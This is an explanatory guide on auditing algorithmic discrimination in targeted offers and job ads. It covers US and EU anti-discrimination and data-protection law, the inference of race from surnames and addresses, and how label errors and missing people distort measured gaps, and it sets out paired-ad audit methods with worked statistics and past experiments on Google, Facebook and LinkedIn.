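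### The legal tests in the United States

Disparate treatment requires proof of intent. The claimant offers evidence that the protected trait was a reason for the decision, such as a race marker in the mailing list or a similar person outside the group whom the firm treated better. The firm then gives a lawful reason, and the claimant tries to prove that this reason is a pretext. Choosing a proxy to exclude a group also counts as intentional, and business necessity is not a defence to disparate treatment.

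Disparate impact does not require proof of intent. In housing the claim has three steps, which would apply to the same bank's threshold as follows if the bank were advertising mortgages.

1. The challenger must prove that the practice caused a discriminatory effect or predictably will cause one, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Reinstates 2013 Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2023) explains. A gap in the figures is not enough. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court required the challenger to point to a policy that causes it.
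2. The bank must show that the threshold is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest, for example a model that predicts repayment instead of profit.

The second and third steps appear in Housing Online's summary. Employment law follows a similar order, but the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The US test resembles the EU's, except that in the United States the challenger usually has to prove the alternative. That is a serious burden for outsiders, who cannot test other models on the firm's data.

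### What the laws cover and what they leave out

| Law | Offers | Traits | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Race Equality Directive (2000) | Jobs, education, social protection, goods, services and housing | Racial or ethnic origin | Covered |
| EU gender directives (2004 and 2006) | Jobs, goods and services, except media content, advertising and education | Sex | Covered |
| EU Employment Equality Directive (2000) | Jobs | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Covered |
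| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII (1964) | Jobs | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Covered by the statute's text |
| US Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Jobs | Age of 40 or over | Covered more narrowly |
| US Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental and financing of homes | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Covered, by a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
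| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Credit | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Disputed |
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VI (1964) | Federally funded programmes | Race, colour, national origin | Not open to private claimants |

The EU exception for advertising concerns its content, so it is debatable whether it also protects a platform that shows a loan advertisement mainly to men. EU directives do not protect people from age or disability discrimination in ordinary services such as insurance, though many national laws do. In the United States, two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age. Older people there therefore have little recourse when a neutral targeting rule keeps them from seeing a vacancy. None of the US statutes in the table covers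 a neutral rule for handing out grocery discounts.

Poverty is the largest gap in legal protection. The US credit statute protects people whose income comes from public assistance, but not people with low wages. France added economic vulnerability to its list of protected traits in 2016, but elsewhere poor people usually depend on an overlap with another trait. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer that trains a model to find staff who are rarely late. In the example, poorer people live further from work and arrive late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, they may have a claim for indirect discrimination, but other poor people who face the same obstacle have no claim.

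Software can also sort people into categories that match no protected trait, such as people who resemble a shop's least profitable customers. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that most statutes do not cover such sorting even when it reinforces social inequality, and recommends considering rules for each sector, since lending and advertising raise different issues. An investigator can still measure the resulting gaps in who gets offers. These belong in the findings under unfairness, without any suggestion that they break discrimination law.

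### The US retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, a presidential order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Credit was among the first areas to change. On November 13, 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to amend Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. On April 22, 2026, it published the final rule unchanged from the proposal, effective July 21. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the rule deletes the "effects test", the regulation's older name for disparate impact, and states that the act does not provide for one. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when it supervised lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes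 Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Whether the act itself covers disparate impact is a separate question. The CFPB argues that it does not, because the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits and, in the Bureau's view, lacks the language about effects that persuaded the Supreme Court to accept such claims in employment and housing. Opponents of the rule dispute that reading and also cite the act's history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), the founding case on disparate impact, as a guide. Regulation B had followed that report since 1977.

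The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers indirect discrimination. Federal trial courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under it, for example in *Ramirez v GreenPoint Mortgage Funding* (2008), though an appeals court voiced doubts in *Garcia v Johanns* (2006). The Bureau's proposal went further, contending that no court had made a specific holding on the question. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a claimant can still argue that the act covers indirect discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a claimant may win the argument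 about the statute and still recover nothing for the time the rule was in force.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026) reports that fair housing and advocacy groups filed the first in the District of Columbia on May 27, alleging a breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. The second, filed in Massachusetts in October, also challenges new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders direct credit to groups that would otherwise go without. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. A bank that found it had overlooked Black customers could therefore no longer set up a programme reserved for them.

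Housing law has changed less. HUD, the federal housing department, proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rule and leave the matter to the courts. This was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) reopened it for comment on a related change. Deleting the rule would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, and Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. The doctrine is also older than the rule. According to HUD (2023), every federal appeals court that considered the question before 2013 accepted liability for discriminatory effects. Because a mortgage is both credit and housing, a mortgage borrower can use the Fair Housing Act, unlike a credit card customer.

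Legal protection is weaker for public benefits. In *Alexander v Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court barred private suits for disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change in July, and HUD proposed one in August. If a funded agency's advertising spending unintentionally leaves out most Spanish speakers, there may soon be no federal body willing to object.

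The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, declared in August that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. It had brought some under its general power over unfair business practices, which was one of the few federal ways to challenge discounts and other offers that no civil rights statute covers. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims over credit.

Some states still have strict rules of their own, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections. An investigator should record the state and the product first, because the same gap may be grounds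 for a legal claim with a mortgage but not with a credit card.

### Should a firm answer for effects it did not intend?

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it encourages the discrimination the law forbids. The CFPB warns that a lender that fears being sued over a gap between groups may start to consider race when it designs its policies. HUD also argues that the rules push organisations towards racial balancing, which raises constitutional problems, and expose them to liability for gaps they may not know about. The FTC adds in a press release that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently", so liability would have no natural limit.

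That last objection is not decisive, because a gap alone does not break the law. The firm can justify its rule at the second step, and in housing the challenger must first prove that a particular policy caused the gap. The worry about balancing is harder to dismiss. A firm that does not want to defend itself in court may adjust its numbers, and searching for a fairer model does involve looking at group data. Chien and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether a system that takes race into account to shrink a gap is itself disparate treatment. One camp thinks the law should forbid classifying people by race, and the other thinks it should dismantle group hierarchies, even if that means taking race into account.

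An industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. Supporters of disparate-impact liability can point to an estimate, cited by Rouzer, that financial institutions would earn about $2 billion more a year if they offered Black customers products at the same rate as white customers. If the estimate is right, the incentive has not been enough to get institutions to make those offers.

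Supporters of the CFPB's rule reply that disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy. But a model trained to predict profit can end up using a proxy for race that nobody chose. Suppose Alice's bank uses such a model, and most of the safe borrowers it passes over are Black. To show disparate treatment, she would have to prove an intent that may not exist, whereas under disparate impact the bank would have to explain why it needs to keep a cheaper loan from people who would repay it.

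## Establish which group people belong to and who is missing from the data

All of these measures assume that the investigator knows whether each person belongs to group A or group B, but often nobody has recorded this. A bank that never asks about race cannot check whether its model passes over Black customers. Many platforms choose not to ask for such details when people sign up because they worry about privacy and misuse. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race unless the loan is a mortgage, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and religion. Such rules make it harder to discriminate directly, but they also make it harder to detect discrimination through proxies.

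### Where group labels come from

A person's own answer is usually the best label for their group. Meta and LinkedIn invite users to state their demographic details and use the answers to check their systems, but outside auditors can't see those answers. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If the Black users who see the fewest job advertisements are also the most likely to skip the question, the measured gap between Black users and others will be too small.

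*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports that outside auditors in the United States commonly use voter files to identify people's race. A few states, including North Carolina, have public voter records that show race, and auditors can turn these into audiences for test advertisements. The files are cheap, and the voters stated their race themselves. But they leave out anyone who hasn't registered to vote, and most states' files don't include race.

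Some researchers recruit a panel of volunteers who report which group they belong to and share what they see online. This costs more than using voter files, and the panel has to be very large to study a single offer. If an advertisement reaches one person in 200, a panel of 1,000 will include about five people who saw it.

An advertiser often has only the platform's own labels, which come from users' settings or from guesses based on their browsing. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms don't publish estimates of how accurate these labels are and that outside audits disagree about it. Buying labels from a data broker may not help, since earlier studies found them less accurate than a coin flip. Errors in platform labels can also be linked to the ad delivery being tested. If a platform mislabels a woman as a man because of her browsing, it may also show her the advertisements it shows to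 men. The campaign report will then count her as a man who saw the job advertisement, and the gap between men and women will look larger than it is.

The remaining option is to infer people's group from other information. LinkedIn estimates age from graduation dates and gender from first names. Airbnb had people look at users' names and photos and record the race they perceived. Perceived race is arguably the right thing for Airbnb to measure, because a host who discriminates by race reacts to the race he perceives, even when he is wrong.

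### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The commonest way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Researchers have used it to study lending, health care and tax audits. The auditor first looks up the racial make-up of the person's surname in a list from the Census Bureau, then adjusts that estimate using the area where the person lives:

probability of a group = (group's share of the surname × share of the group living in the area) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

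Take a surname whose bearers are 60% white and 40% Black. The person lives in an area that is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans, so it is four times as likely an address for a Black person. The probability that this person is Black is

(0.4 × 4) ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.6 ÷ 2.2 = 0.73

This can happen even if the area isn't mostly Black. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by nearly five to one, so the area would still have slightly more white residents. If someone with the same surname lives in an area where white people are four times as likely to live as Black people, the probability that the person is Black falls to 0.4 ÷ 2.8, or 0.14.

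The method assumes that, within each race, people with a given surname live in the same places as everyone else. It also tends to label Black people in mostly white suburbs as white. They may be better off than average, so an audit of a cheap loan could mislabel many of the Black customers who would qualify for it.

To count people in each group, it is better to add up the probabilities than to label each person. A hundred people who each have a 0.73 probability of being Black count as 73 Black people and 27 white people, whereas labelling everyone above 0.5 as Black would count all hundred as Black. But an auditor building an audience for an advertisement needs a cut-off to decide who goes on the list. Imana and colleagues tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters with a cut-off of 0.5, which Meta also uses. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups.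 Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black.

The method is also hard to use in much of the EU. France and Germany, for example, do not record ethnicity in their censuses, so neither has a comparable table for surnames or areas.

### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose a bank offers a loan to 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are of equal size. The auditor's labels are right 80% of the time in both groups, and the errors have nothing to do with who gets the offer. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

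- rate for people labelled A = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%
- rate for people labelled B = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

The 10-point gap reads as 6 points. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

An auditor who knows how accurate the labels are can undo this by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but that also magnifies any difference that arose by chance. With the North Carolina error rates, the multiplier is only about 0.35, so a true 10-point gap would appear as 3.5 points.

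The correction fails when labeling errors are related to who receives the offer, which is a real risk when labels are based on addresses. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people in group A live in the north of a city and 800 of 1,000 in group B live in the south. The auditor labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B, and is again right 80% of the time. The bank mails its offer to 50% of people in the north and 40% of people in the south, without regard to group. The measured gap is 10 points, but the true gap is 6, since 48% of group A and 42% of group B received the offer. Dividing the measured gap by 0.6 would raise it to almost 17 points. It is therefore worth getting true labels for a small sample to check whether people with wrong labels receive offers at the same rate as other members of their own group.

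### What inferred labels do to an advertising audit

Imana and colleagues studied how errors in group labels affect a paired-ad audit, which runs two advertisements at the same time to the same audience and compares who saw each. They proved that, under their assumptions, the errors never create skew where there is none and always make real skew look smaller. They had expected the errors to exaggerate skew in some cases. The errors affect both advertisements equally, so they cancel out if the platform treats the two alike. If it does not, the people mislabelled into each group make the two results look more similar.

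Their formulas show how easily this can mislead an auditor. Suppose an audience of 10,000 is half Black and half white, and each advertisement normally reaches 6.5% of it. The platform shows a job advertisement to Black users at 20% below the normal rate and to white users at 20% above it, and shows a neutral advertisement to both groups equally. The table compares correct labels with labels that have the North Carolina error rates.

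| | Correct labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement, viewers labelled Black | 260 | 325 |
| Job advertisement, viewers labelled white | 390 | 371 |
| Black share of the job advertisement's viewers | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Black share of the neutral advertisement's viewers | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Measured skew | 10.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Test statistic (1.64 or more is significant) | 3.6 | 1.2 |

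The auditor with inferred labels would report no significant skew. In the researchers' simulations with an audience of this size, inferred labels hid skew when the platform had cut delivery to Black users by roughly 8% to 26%. Larger audiences narrowed that range. Raising the BISG cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But a stricter cut-off also drops people whose names and addresses point less clearly to one race, so finding enough people for the audience costs more.

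Imana and colleagues also propose a correction. They use the platform's totals to infer how strongly it skewed delivery, estimate how many viewers have the wrong label, and move them to the right group before testing. In the simulations, this detected skew that the uncorrected test missed. However, the correction accounts only for the expected error and assumes the error rates are known exactly. It also enlarges chance differences, so the test will probably produce more false alarms than the usual 5%.

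The theorems assume that the platform's skew depends on people's true race, not on anything tied to the errors in the labels. Imana and colleagues find some support for this assumption in Meta's system, which relies on detailed data about behaviour. If a platform favoured particular neighbourhoods, an audit with address-based labels could overstate the skew, as in the example of the divided city. Consistent with this, a study of Uber users by Aaron Rieke and co-authors, which Imana and colleagues cite, found that using inferred race sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the size of a disparity, but could still be useful for finding its direction.

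### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to anyone who collects or infers these labels. Article 9 forbids the use of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other traits, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm can compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data.

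Inferring ethnicity from a name probably does not avoid the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data because they allow conclusions about the customer's health. *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes an amendment that would have moved away from this approach. The Commission later dropped a change to the treatment of sensitive data from its final proposal, as Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 9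 remains unchanged until those negotiations end.

The EU's AI Act added an exception for bias testing. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that place targeted job advertisements, score people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It now also covers firms that only use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. A shop could therefore rely on it to test a model that hands out discounts. The regulation declares bias detection a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. A firm must meet all of these conditions:

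1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The firm limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. It controls and documents access, and the people with access must keep the data confidential.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
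6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

For most systems this is allowed but not required. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep such testing strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to The National Law Review, and the final version does require strict necessity.

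The conditions protect customers but hinder outside investigators. A university or consumer group that audits someone else's system is neither its provider nor its user, so Article 4a gives it no permission. The fourth condition will probably stop a bank from sharing its labelled records with such a group, and under the fifth, the labels may be gone by the time anyone sues. Outsiders can still ask volunteers for explicit consent, which is a separate exception in Article 9. Even with permission, a bank that has never asked its customers about ethnicity has to ask them now, and some will refuse.

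### People about whom there is too little data

Even perfect labels would cover only the people in the records. In *Algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2023), an economist at MIT, describes people about whom a system can make no prediction because it has too little data on them. She separates this from bias with a simple equation, which in words is

prediction = what is known about the person × weights learned from other people + error

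Most research on bias examines the weights. In algorithmic exclusion, the facts about the person are missing, so even fair weights are no help.

Tucker says people go missing from data because their data are sparse or fragmented. Boston offered drivers an app that used their phones' sensors to find potholes. Poorer neighbourhoods had fewer smartphones and so produced less data, which could have left their roads unrepaired. The city solved this by having only its own staff use the app. In other cases the data exist, but a firm cannot tell that scattered records belong to the same person. Firms often match records by name, address, e-mail or phone number, but the poorest households move often, and about 35 million US phone numbers pass to new owners each year. Tucker also reports that researchers studying mortgage discrimination found more misspellings and missing addresses in Black borrowers'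 records, though she calls this evidence anecdotal.

The gaps in brokers' data can be very large. In one study that Tucker describes, researchers asked 14 data brokers for the age and gender of a panel of 35,000 people as they arrived at a website. One broker had predictions for 14,342 of them (about 41%), the most of any, but 12 of the 14 had predictions for fewer than 7%. This was partly because brokers struggled to match the cookies (small files that identify a browser). In another study, researchers sent brokers names from North Carolina's voter file and found that failures to match differed by race.

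Sparse data can also keep an advertisement running longer. Anja Lambrecht and Tucker ran Google search advertisements on 865 names associated with Black or white Americans, and found that the advertisements kept appearing longer in searches for the Black names. They explain that Google shows a new advertisement until it has enough data to judge it, which takes longer for these names because people search for them less often. An unwanted advertisement, such as one for criminal records, can therefore last longer for the group with less data.

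Being absent from the data can also protect people. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2025) points to the Nazi effort to identify and kill Roma and Sinti, many of whom survived because their naming practices and frequent moves made them hard to trace. Tucker proposes that regulations treat exclusion as a harm equal in importance to bias and discrimination. That would give investigators a reason to look for it, but a remedy that required firms to collect more data about poor people would also make those people easier to track. A lender could instead let people without enough data supply their own evidence, such as rent payments.

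### How missing people disappear from the audit too

A firm often makes no offer to someone it cannot score, and that person will also be missing from the firm's records when an auditor works from them. In the earlier table of the invented bank's loan, the choice of audience passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.83, if the auditor counts only people in the bank's data. Among everyone who would qualify, the bank placed 57% of group A and 40% of group B in its audience, a ratio of 0.70, which fails. Tucker notes that only one of the twelve parts of a published framework for auditing algorithms concerns input data, and that this part checks whether the data are representative, not whether they are missing.

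Platforms also have users they cannot classify. Google labels users male, female or unknown, but advertisers targeting by gender can reach only men and women. People who are not logged in are harder to label, so unknown users are especially common on search engines. According to Corpus and Koenecke, unknown users are also more likely to be poor or non-binary. An advertiser who tries to correct a gender gap by running one campaign for men and one for women will therefore exclude them altogether. The state agency advertising help for small businesses had to solve this problem.

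Users whose group is unknown can also change the result of an audit. If an advertisement reached 4,000 men, 3,000 women and 3,000 users of unknown gender, women made up 43% of the users with a gender label. If all the unknown users were men, the true figure would be 30%, and if they were all women, it would be 60%. An auditor should report that range and, where possible, narrow it by asking a sample of users their gender.

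### Counting people who are not in the records

One way to count missing people is to subtract the people in the records from an outside total. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does this for credit files, which lenders use to approve loans and often to choose who gets offers. It subtracts the number of credit records from the number of adults in census data. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimates that 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that was too old or contained too little information for a common scoring model to score. A lender that requires a score would leave out both groups, about 32 million people.

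The same document shows how much an estimate made by subtraction can depend on which records are counted. In 2015 the Bureau estimated that 25.9 million adults had no record in 2010. Kambara cuts that to 13.5 million, because the earlier data left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of those people moved into the group with a record but no score, so the combined share of adults with no record or no score hardly changed, from 19.3% to 18.5%. That combined share is the safer figure for studying who can get a loan offer. Kambara leaves differences between groups for later work, so the 2015 report's comparisons of consumer groups still rest on the incomplete data.

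Duplicates cause errors in the other direction. If an area has 1,000 adults and 970 credit files, 3% of adults seem to have no file. If 40 of the files are second files for people already counted, the true share is 7%. The Bureau therefore discards files that vanish within four years, which it suspects are fragments of someone's main file.

Subtracting the firm's count for each group from the census count also requires group labels that mean the same thing in both sources. If the census uses the race people choose for themselves and the firm's labels come from BISG, some of the difference between the counts will come from the labeling method. Adding up people's BISG probabilities for each group helps, as does checking the labels against people in the same area whose race is known.

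An investigator can avoid subtraction by starting with people instead of records, as the studies of data brokers did. She draws a random sample of qualified people in each group from a source independent of the firm and, with their consent, sends the firm their contact details to see whom it can find. She adds the group labels only after the answers come back, so the firm never learns them. If the firm finds 800 of 1,000 people in group B, about 20% of the group is missing, give or take 2.5 points. This method needs the firm's cooperation or a legal order, and the sample will miss some of the same people the firm does, because those who move often are also hard for a survey to reach. Censuses also undercount poor people, so both methods will probably underestimate the number of missing people.

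## Test who is shown an advertisement

Even an auditor with good group labels can't learn much from a single advertisement. If a job advertisement reaches an audience that is 60% men, the platform may have predicted that men would click on it, but more men may also have been online that day, or a cosmetics firm may have outbid the employer for the women. A paired-ad audit runs a second advertisement alongside the first, so that who is online and what rivals bid affect both. If one reaches 60% men and the other 45%, the most likely cause is how the platform handles the two advertisements.

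Ali and colleagues developed the method on Facebook in 2019, and later auditors adapted it to ads for particular jobs and colleges. Auditors need only an ordinary advertiser's account to use it.

### How to run the audit

1. Choose two comparable offers. They should require the same things of applicants but differ in one way that might lead the platform to favour a group, such as the make-up of each employer's current staff. Give both advertisements the same wording and a neutral picture, such as a logo, and link each to the real offer. Write down in advance which group each one is likely to reach.
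2. Build a balanced audience. Upload a list with equal numbers from each group, often taken from voter records, and add no other targeting. An unequal list would affect both advertisements alike, but it would leave few viewers in one group and shut that group out of real offers.
3. Run both advertisements at the same time with equal budgets. Use the same bidding method, campaign goal and duration, and start only when the platform has approved both.
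4. Read the breakdown of recipients. Use reach, not impressions.
5. Test whether the difference between the two audiences is larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat the test on fresh audiences. The platform learns who responded the first time and may use this in a second run on the same people.

When a platform doesn't report a trait, auditors can infer it from viewers' locations. Facebook tells advertisers the gender of viewers but not their race, and in 2021 LinkedIn reported neither. Both report where viewers are. Auditors therefore build a list in which, for example, all the Raleigh voters are Black and all the Charlotte voters are white, so any viewer reported in Raleigh is Black.

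The auditor then has to run the test again with a "flipped" list of white voters from Raleigh and Black voters from Charlotte. Suppose the platform ignores race but shows one college's advertisement to twice as many people in Raleigh, where the college is better known, and shows another college's advertisement equally in both cities. On the original list, the first college seems to reach an audience that is 67% Black, against 50% for the second. On the flipped list, the first college's share falls to 33%. If the gap reverses when the cities are swapped, it comes from location rather than race.

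### How large the gap has to be

Auditors usually compare the two audiences with a z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (group's share of audience 1 − group's share of audience 2) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the group's share of both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each advertisement. Suppose 1,000 people see each advertisement, and women make up 55% of the first audience and 45% of the second. The gap is 0.10 and p is 0.50. The square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.001 + 0.001) is 0.0224, so z is 0.10 ÷ 0.0224, or about 4.5. If the platform treated the two advertisements alike, chance would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty, and a z beyond 4.5 less than once in 100,000.

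This calculation assumes that the 1,000 impressions went to 1,000 different people. If they went to only 250, z falls to about 2.2, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96 but not the stricter 2.58 that Ali and colleagues required. An auditor who predicted the direction of the gap in advance can use 1.64 instead of 1.96, since only a gap in that direction counts.

Small audits miss real differences. When the group makes up about half of each audience, these are the smallest gaps that reach 1.96:

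| People who saw each advertisement | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 350 | 7.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points |

If the true gap equals the smallest gap the test would count as statistically significant, the test will still miss it about half the time. An auditor who finds no significant gap should therefore report how large a gap the test could have found.

Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If there is no skew, nine tests at the usual 0.05 threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one. A common correction, Holm's method, ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard for the strongest. With six tests, the strongest result must have a probability below 0.05 ÷ 6 of arising by chance, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on until one fails.

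### Early experiments

Platforms have changed their systems since the experiments of 2013 to 2024, so the figures describe how those systems worked at the time. The experiments still show what an advertising system can do without instructions to do it, and how auditors gradually ruled out other explanations.

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. A company that sold public records ran advertisements on searches for many of these names. On the Reuters website, where Google supplied the advertisements, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's advertisements for Black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. Sweeney reports a chi-square of 14.32, equivalent to a z of 3.8. On Google's own site, 92% of the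 company's advertisements for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-identifying names. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name.

The company told Sweeney that it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, so the difference could have come from the company's choices, Google's system or the public's clicks. Sweeney also varied the name in the search and not the person searching, so the experiment measured what people read about a group. An audit of offers has to measure which offers members of the group are shown.

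In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used simulated viewers to test who is shown an advertisement. They ran 1,000 automated browsers, set half to male and half to female on Google's settings page, and sent them all to the same 100 job websites. The browsers then collected advertisements from the *Times of India* site. Google showed advertisements for a coaching service promising "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the male profiles and 318 times to the female ones.

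When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, all to male profiles. That was too few for a significant result, and three variations on the design were also inconclusive. The researchers couldn't see inside the system, so they couldn't tell whether the advertiser had targeted men or Google had made the choice.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) investigated why an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached over 20% more men than women. They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted men and women alike. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click. The higher price of reaching women explained the gap, while World Bank figures on women's education and work in each country did not. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click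 cost around 12 cents for either sex, with clicks from women costing a fraction of a cent more. Men also received more impressions on three other platforms.

Lambrecht and Tucker studied only one advertisement, so they could show that competition can produce skew but not how an advertisement's content affects who the platform shows it to. Ali and colleagues tested this by running advertisements for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and aimed at the same audience. Those for lumber work reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Supermarket cashier advertisements reached an audience that was 85% women. Some of their housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black.

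### How to hold qualifications constant

Comparing who is shown advertisements for lumberjacks and cashiers can't separate qualifications from stereotypes, because an employer can argue that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), US law accepts a skew in job advertisements that reflects legitimate differences in qualification, but it is stricter about housing.

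Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, solved this by pairing jobs that need the same skills at companies whose workforces differ. Delivering pizza and delivering groceries require similar skills, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women. Nobody outside the platform knows how many of the people online are qualified women, but that number is the same for both advertisements, so it cancels out when the auditor compares them. If the platform shows the Instacart job to relatively more women, qualifications can't be the reason.

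The researchers ran each pair of advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, three times on each platform, with a different audience each time. They asked both platforms to find people likely to apply.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 runs | None |
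| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 runs | None |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (cars) | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs, in the unexpected direction |

Facebook's skew always matched the existing workforce. LinkedIn's one significant result barely passed the significance threshold, and one false positive in nine tests would not be surprising.

The LinkedIn tests are evidence against a large skew, but they don't rule out a modest one. LinkedIn hid the location of viewers in counties where two or fewer people had seen the advertisement, so the researchers could not classify 31% to 43% of impressions. In one run, the classified audience was 49% women for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. This gap is in the same direction as the difference between the two companies' workforces, but it is not statistically significant (z = 1.6). With about 450 classified impressions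 for each advertisement, only a gap of about 6.5 points or more would be significant.

Holding qualifications constant brings a finding closer to the legal test. It ties the gap to a particular practice, the platform's delivery of advertisements, as a disparate-impact claim requires. It also rules out a difference in qualifications, the justification a platform would most naturally offer for showing a job advertisement to a skewed audience. How well it does this depends on which jobs are compared. Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 audit but not this one, told MIT Technology Review that selling cars and selling jewellery might call for different qualifications, but that the difference between delivering pizza and groceries is negligible.

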